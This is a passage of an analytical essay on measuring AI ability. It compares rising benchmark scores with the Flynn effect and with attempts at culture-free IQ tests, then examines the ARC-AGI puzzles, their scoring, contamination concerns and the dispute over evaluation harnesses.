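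Most of the doubts about a benchmark score don't apply to this proof. The answer could not have been in the training data, because nobody knew it. There was no test format to get used to, and a computer verified all 17 million lines, so neither lenient grading nor a lucky guess can explain the result.

The proof has its own limits as evidence. Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore shows what Claude could do with an expert's help, not what it would have done alone. People also hear about the problems AI solves but seldom about its failed attempts. A proof shows that success is possible, but a benchmark gives a better idea of how often a model succeeds because its list of problems is fixed.

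The proof also came from a different company's model than the 97.6%. But in October 2026 OpenAI also released an AI proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*.

Flynn argued that if the rise in test scores were a rise in intelligence, there would be a renaissance, and there was none. This argument fails for AI in mathematics, where AI has now produced something very like a renaissance. His argument about the past also fails for AI. Calling half the population of 1909 disabled was absurd because they were plainly competent outside the test, but it is reasonable to say that the models of July 2025 were poor at research mathematics. They solved about 5% of Tier 4, and outside the test they had proved nothing comparable to the Riemann hypothesis.

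There is also less reason to be suspicious of a jump in AI scores than of the Flynn effect. The brains of 1982 were biologically almost the same as those of 1952, so a 21-point jump in IQ scores needed a special explanation. A new AI model is a different system from the last one, and its developer has usually changed the training to make it more capable, so a large real improvement is ordinary.

The proofs make it very hard to argue that Tier 4 scores rose only because of practice. Practice may still have contributed alongside growth in capability, and the proofs don't show how much each did, so some of the points on Tier 4 may not reflect research ability.

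### Where Flynn's argument still works

The proofs support benchmarks in mathematics and, to some extent, in related fields such as programming, but they provide little evidence about benchmarks of legal advice or office work. So outside evidence strongly supports part of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but there may be hardly any for another part.

Some gains in AI scores have already failed a check like Flynn's. For example, newer models' lead over older ones on school science questions almost disappeared when the models completed sentences instead of choosing answers from a list.

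Office work is less clear. The top two models on the index in November 2026 still fell short of the standard Epoch applies to its own staff. If scores on a benchmark of office tasks rose from 40% to 95% and employers still had to redo as much of the work as before, Flynn's argument would apply almost unchanged. The benchmark would be measuring something real but minor, such as skill at short tasks with clear instructions.

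This argument depends on enough time having passed, though. Flynn could look back over half a century, long enough for any practical effects of the gains to appear. Firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, so the lack of a visible effect after six months is weak evidence against a benchmark.

Testers can also avoid the vagueness of "renaissance" by naming a specific result outside the test beforehand. For a benchmark of office work, that result could be the share of a model's reports that an employer accepts without changes.

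## Attempts to build tests free of culture, and the ARC benchmarks for AI

Raven's matrices, on which scores rose so fast between generations, were one of several attempts to write a test that people of any background could take on equal terms. Test designers usually began by removing language, but critics usually found that the test still depended on something people learn in some places and not in others. Since 2019, AI researchers have made a similar attempt with the ARC puzzles, whose author wanted them to require only what every small child knows.

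### Tests without words

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its army wanted to sort recruits by mental ability, but many could not read English. A committee led by the psychologist Robert Yerkes wrote Army Alpha for the men who could read English and Army Beta for the rest. In Beta, the men traced routes through mazes, counted the blocks in a drawing, continued rows of symbols and drew the missing parts of pictures. The examiners explained the tasks mostly by gesture, while an assistant solved examples on a blackboard.

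Beta required no reading, but recruits still had to use a pencil, work quickly and know something about American life. They had to complete pictures such as a tennis court without a net and a phonograph without a horn. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen Jay Gould repeats the anthropologist Franz Boas's story of a Sicilian recruit who was given a picture of a house without a chimney. The recruit added a crucifix, as on the houses at home, and got no credit.

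Gould also gave Beta to 53 Harvard students. Six got only a C, which he took as evidence against the test. In 2019 Russell Warne and colleagues gave it to other students and concluded that Gould had misdescribed the test and that it did measure intelligence. They may well be right about American students, but a test that ranks those students sensibly can still be unfair to the Sicilian.

In Florence Goodenough's 1926 test, children drew a man instead of interpreting pictures. The scorer counted details such as a neck, clothes and the right number of fingers, ignoring artistic merit. But children differ in how much they draw and in how many pictures of people they see. When Wayne Dennis later compared six-year-old boys from 40 groups around the world, the group averages ranged from 52 to 125, and groups with more experience of pictures tended to score higher. In 1950 Goodenough and Dale Harris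 called the search for a culture-free test "illusory", and Goodenough apologised for using her test to compare races in an early study.

### A matrix puzzle step by step

In 1938 the British psychologist John Raven published a test made of abstract patterns, so nobody needed to recognise a phonograph or draw a man. A typical puzzle, invented here, has nine spaces in three rows:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
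| square, one dot | circle, two dots | triangle, three dots |
| circle, one dot | triangle, two dots | square, three dots |
| triangle, one dot | square, two dots | ? |

Below are eight pictures, one of which belongs in the empty space. The number of dots goes from one to three across each row, so the missing picture has three dots. Each row contains a square, a circle and a triangle, and the last row lacks a circle. The answer is a circle with three dots. The wrong options include a circle with two dots, which people who found only the rule about shapes might choose.

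Someone who solves this has also accepted several conventions:

- The pictures form a table, which one reads along the rows or down the columns.
- Shape and number matter, but small flaws in the printing do not.
- Somebody has hidden a rule in the pattern on purpose, and it has no exceptions.
- Exactly one option is right, even if another would look better in the space.
- One works alone and does not ask what the pattern is for.

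A weaver taking Raven's test might reasonably choose the picture that best matches its neighbours. This works in the easiest puzzles, which look like pieces cut out of wallpaper. In later puzzles matching is no longer enough, and the weaver has to notice this without being told.

### From "culture-free" to "culture-fair"

In 1940 the British psychologist Raymond Cattell published what he called a culture-free test. It too used abstract figures. In later versions people continued a series, picked the odd one out, completed a matrix and decided where a dot could go so that it lay, for example, inside a circle but outside a square. They still had to choose from printed options and finish each part within a few minutes. The publisher later called the test "culture-fair", which is a weaker claim because a fair test may depend on things people have learned, as long as everyone has had about the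 same chance to learn them.

Allison Davis and Kenneth Eells focused on social class within the United States. Eells had found that children from richer homes did especially well on some questions that seemed to test what their parents talked about, such as one about symphonies and composers. In 1953 he and Davis published a test called the Davis-Eells Games. The examiner read everything aloud, there was no time pressure, and the problems were cartoons of everyday situations that Davis and Eells thought children of every class would know.

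The Games failed at their main purpose. Several studies in the 1950s found class differences about as large as on ordinary intelligence tests, and the Games predicted schoolwork less well. Jensen would say the gap had never come from the content. But Davis and Eells may have removed the wrong things, as Haan did with most of the changes to the syllogisms. Children still had to answer an adult's odd questions about imaginary people and pick the one answer the adult had in mind. The results are strong evidence that reading, speed and refined vocabulary were not the main causes of the gap, but only weak evidence against other differences between homes.

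### Raven scores in different countries

Raven's test was used more widely than the others because it needs almost no translation. In 2009 Symen Brouwers, Fons van de Vijver and Dianne van Hemert combined results from 798 samples, covering about 244,000 people in 45 countries. Samples with more schooling scored higher, as did samples from countries with more developed education. These are averages over very different studies, so they can't show that schooling caused the differences, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that schooling doesn't affect the ability Raven's measures.

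The most bitter dispute concerns sub-Saharan Africa. Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen had put the average IQ there below 70 and treated it as a measure of real ability. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the literature more systematically and found that Africans' scores on Raven's tests averaged about 80 by American norms. Lynn and Gerhard Meisenberg replied that many of the samples in the review were of elites, and gave 68 as the best estimate. Wicherts and colleagues answered that Lynn and Meisenberg were more likely to count a sample as representative if its scores were low, and that their judgments did not follow from how researchers had recruited the participants.

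That is a serious fault, since anyone can get a low average by excluding high scores as unrepresentative. But the right samples would show only how well people performed. Wicherts and colleagues found that Raven's was a weaker indicator of general intelligence in Africa than in the West and often measured other things too. They concluded that nobody knows how much the scores reflect general intelligence there.

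Lynn and Meisenberg also cite international school tests, which gave an even lower figure of 66. These tests are weak support, because poor schooling would lower both kinds of score. Read literally, an average of 68 would mean that more than half the population is intellectually disabled, which is as absurd here as it was for the people of 1909. Wicherts and colleagues found a gap of 20 points, which is about the size of the rise among Dutch conscripts in thirty years.

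### Greenfield's argument and the usual reply

Patricia Greenfield, an American psychologist who had worked in Senegal and Mexico, argued in *You Can't Take It with You* (1997) that no ability test can be free of culture, because a test is itself a cultural product. A matrix, for example, is a way of arranging information that only some cultures use constantly. She wrote that tester and test-taker must agree on what makes an answer good, what counts as knowing something, and how people talk to each other.

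Her own work illustrates the second point. After unschooled Wolof children in Senegal said that one glass held more water than another, she asked why they thought so, and they said nothing. When she asked instead why it was so, they answered easily. The first question rests on the assumption, taught in schools, that a person's opinion is separate from the fact and needs its own defence.

The usual reply is that tests differ in how much they depend on culture. Jensen, for instance, preferred the term "culture-reduced." An English vocabulary test is useless for someone who speaks only Tswana, and Raven's matrices are plainly better. Greenfield's argument doesn't refute this, since a test can be imperfect and still be an improvement.

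The reply assumes that a test with less visible content depends less on culture, which is doubtful. In Malda's South African study, the rural Tswana children nearly matched the Afrikaans children on items with drawings of porridge pots and similar things, but were far behind on Raven's. Taking out the porridge pots removes something the Tswana children know well but keeps the conventions of the puzzle, which the Afrikaans children may have had more practice with. Serpell's result with wire and pencils suggests that a better approach would be to use several kinds of material that favour different groups.

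### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, approached the problem from the side of AI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A program that plays chess superbly may owe its skill to millions of practice games or to knowledge its programmers put in. Its skill at chess is then a poor guide to how it would handle anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows and a limited amount of experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula is

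intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalisation) / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knew before the task, and the difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the system has seen. Chollet measures these quantities as information, where the information in something is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill of 0.8 on equally difficult tasks, and both have priors of 10, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing skill by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 0.8/20 and 0.8/1000, so the first system is fifty times as intelligent by this definition.

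The comparison works only if the priors are known. Chollet therefore designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), to require only what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge. Infants seem to have this knowledge or acquire it very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose, as well as simple notions of number and shape.

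Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Here is one pair from a simplified puzzle, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
Before         After
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0      0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0      0 3 3 3 0
0 0 0 0 3      0 0 0 0 3
```

Only one cell has changed, and it is the only one inside the green ring, so the rule may be "fill whatever green encloses with yellow". It can't be "turn black cells next to green ones yellow", because several other black cells also touch green and have stayed black. A second pair, in which a ring with a gap stays empty, would support the enclosure rule. The solver then has to fill in a larger grid with several rings, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

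The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things, but they share most of Raven's conventions. A designer has hidden a rule in each puzzle, the rule has no exceptions, and the solver should prefer the simplest rule that fits the examples.

### Scores from 2020 to late 2026

For years AI did badly on ARC. In the first contest, in 2020, the winner among 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The best contest score was still only 33% at the start of 2024 but reached 55.5% during that year's competition, according to ARC Prize (2024), the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests. Much of the gain came from training models further on each puzzle's examples just before they answered. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

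ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but the rules take several steps. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first version. The winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles at a cost of 20 cents each. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how the best systems of that year repeatedly proposed a solution, checked it and revised it.

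In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the puzzles became small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Of the four leading models that ARC Prize listed at launch, the best scored 0.5%.

The following table puts these early scores next to the best ones that ARC Prize's *Results* lists for November 2026.

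| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score | about 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) | 0.5% (March 2026) |
| Best in November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Average person | about 64% | about 60% | about 48% |

People averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles in a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, and OpenAI estimates that they average 48% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3. Both averages are much lower than the 100% that ARC Prize often quotes for humans, which means that at least two of ten testers completed all the levels of each game. The games are therefore solvable, but an ordinary person would not solve them all. A model that scored 60% on any of these tests would have been roughly as good as an average tester, but would have seemed far behind when compared with "humans: 100%".

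Systems that run on modest hardware have also caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 without internet access, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a strong entry that used an open model. In the games, it recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it could consult later.

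### What a score on ARC-AGI-3 measures

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the model took, and squares the result, up to a maximum. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

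A model can therefore get a low score by finishing the games slowly. If it completed every level with three times the human number of actions, it would score only 11%. But slow completion can't explain the scores at the launch, because ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, and a level completed at that point still earns 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% had therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels given more weight.

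Efficiency can also be measured by cost, and people still cost much less than AI. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The cheapest run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing companies' models, cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. The comparison is imperfect because it sets payment for a person's time against payment for computation, and it may not hold for long because AI prices tend to fall quickly.

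### Numbers, pictures and objects

People see an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, but language models have usually received it as rows of digits, like those printed above. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell directly below another comes 30 numbers later in the text, so the cells of a vertical line are spread through the prompt. Low scores might have meant that models could not work out the rules, or only that they could not detect the shapes.

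Yudong Xu and colleagues tested this in 2023. GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 easy ARC puzzles when it was given the grids as digits. It solved nearly twice as many when another program first found the objects in each grid and described them by colour, size and position. GPT-4 also did better on new puzzles that fitted into a single row, where adjacent cells are also adjacent in the text.

These results suggest that the format hid some ability, but each has a weakness. Many ARC puzzles require deciding what counts as an object, so the other program had done some of the reasoning. Puzzles in a single row may be easier for people too.

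Giving models pictures, which had seemed the obvious solution, made matters worse. When Melanie Mitchell, Alessandro Palmarini and Arseny Moskvichev tried simple ARC-style puzzles on GPT-4 in 2023, the version that accepted images did much worse with pictures than the text version did with digits. Pictures are the natural format for people, but these models had learned mainly from text.

A 2025 study by Claas Beger, Mitchell and others was more informative because the team also asked for the rule behind each answer. When the grids were given as digits, the best reasoning models gave about as many right answers as people, but their rules often relied on accidental features of the grids. With pictures, the models gave far fewer right answers, yet a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones, which they then failed to apply. Counting only right answers therefore overstated the models'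 ability with digits and understated it with pictures. The models may not have used the rules they stated, but a rule that correctly describes a hidden pattern is hard to produce by luck.

### The dispute over harnesses

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's engineers examined its attempts and concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, or roughly forty frames, the harness also discarded the oldest part of the record.

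A person in the same position would have to play with severe amnesia and a short diary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test in which the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but the two settings contain no hints about the games, and the company already used them in its own products.

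ARC Prize had good reasons for using a bare harness. It wanted to compare every company's models under the same conditions, and a clever harness may contain its designer's intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University, who had developed it on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The organisers concluded that such harnesses help when the designer's strategy happens to suit the game, but do not make models better at new problems in general. They wanted a model to start as a person arriving at the testing centre would, knowing nothing about the games.

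They also went too far in taking the first game as proof that the text format was not what held models back. The Duke harness let the model search its past observations with code, so it may have helped partly by making up for the lost memory.

Earlier, ARC Prize had studied 160 recorded attempts by two models that scored below 1%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traces their failures to three kinds of bad reasoning, including correctly noticing what a move did while misunderstanding the game as a whole. These descriptions may be accurate without explaining the cause, because a player who keeps losing earlier thoughts would also struggle to understand the whole game.

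Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but called general settings fair if any customer can use them. ARC Prize now reports two conditions. In the Standard harness, the model gets the same minimal interface as every other model and chooses which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. The difference is large:

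| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness and slightly behind with the adapter. ARC Prize's list does not label the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its Standard score was much lower, so the 97.7% presumably came from the adapter. As with CORE-Bench, giving every model the same software did not make the comparison neutral. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead with the adapter is only about two points and comes from single runs, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

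ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also lists scores for different amounts of reasoning. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off and only 17.5% on the "low" setting, possibly because without private reasoning the model did its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept. With the adapter and no reasoning, it scored 96.7%. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, most of the adapter's benefit must have come from better handling of the visible record.

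News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% is fairer and still shows an enormous improvement. But the article's title overstates the harness's role. The model mattered too, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same help. That score was on the public games, which ARC Prize describes as easier than the semi-private ones in its technical report and as harder in its later testing policy, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap of about sixty points between 38.3% and Astra's 99.9%.

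The adapter is the better measure of what a model can do, because ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for people and machines, and people keep their thoughts from one move to the next. The Standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model can manage with only the notes it thinks to write. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should pass under those conditions too. That may be a sensible goal, but none of the human testers had to meet it.

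### Whether a test can be equally new to people and models

ARC-AGI-3's designers banned numerals, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", but the games still draw on the culture of video games. They have levels that get harder, an easy first level that serves as a lesson, an undo button and, in at least one case, three lives. A player must also assume that there is something to win. ARC Prize tested people in San Francisco, where presumably few adults are unfamiliar with these conventions. Its results don't show whether someone who has never played a video game, such as one of the unschooled children in Kunene, could solve the games with core knowledge alone.

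The testers also had years of visual experience. By age twenty, a person has spent more than 100,000 waking hours looking at objects that move, collide and disappear behind each other. A model that receives a frame as 4,096 symbols has to reconstruct all of this from text. Firestone advised putting the machine's limits on people as well, which would be easy here. People would surely score lower if they had to play from pages of digits, and the size of the drop would give some idea of how much of their lead came from the display.

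Models also have the advantage of having read a great deal about games and puzzles, and many have probably practised on puzzles like these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an incident in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, working on a grid of numbers, wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The organisers explain how a company could go further by having a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. They believe something like this happened with the first two versions, perhaps by accident.

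Such practice can raise scores a lot. In 2025 Keya Hu and colleagues trained a small image-processing network only on ARC puzzles and variations of them, and it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, close to an average person. It would not count as being as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition, because almost all its experience was with these puzzles. His formula, which has experience in the denominator, gives the right result here only because the researchers disclosed the training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in that term for GPT-6 Astra, and nobody at all can fill it in for a person.

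Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but doesn't stop a company from training it on other small games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public games. The organisers rightly don't treat such scores as evidence of general ability, since a program that replays a person's moves can also score 100%. Astra's score on the private games is much better evidence. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of each game. A player with much more practice at such games would also need fewer actions, so the result doesn't prove that Astra learns more efficiently than people do.

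So a test can't be equally unfamiliar to people and models, and there is no agreed scale for comparing how unfamiliar it is to each. ARC-AGI-3 reduces the problem better than Raven's did, because the first level of each game teaches the player how that game works. But it did not stay new for long. Leading models' scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, and Faisal reports that a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, should appear in early 2027. The games were newest to the models in March 2026, but the only official scores from that time come from a harness without the Provider Adapter's help with memory, so we don't know how well those models would have done with the memory that every human tester had.
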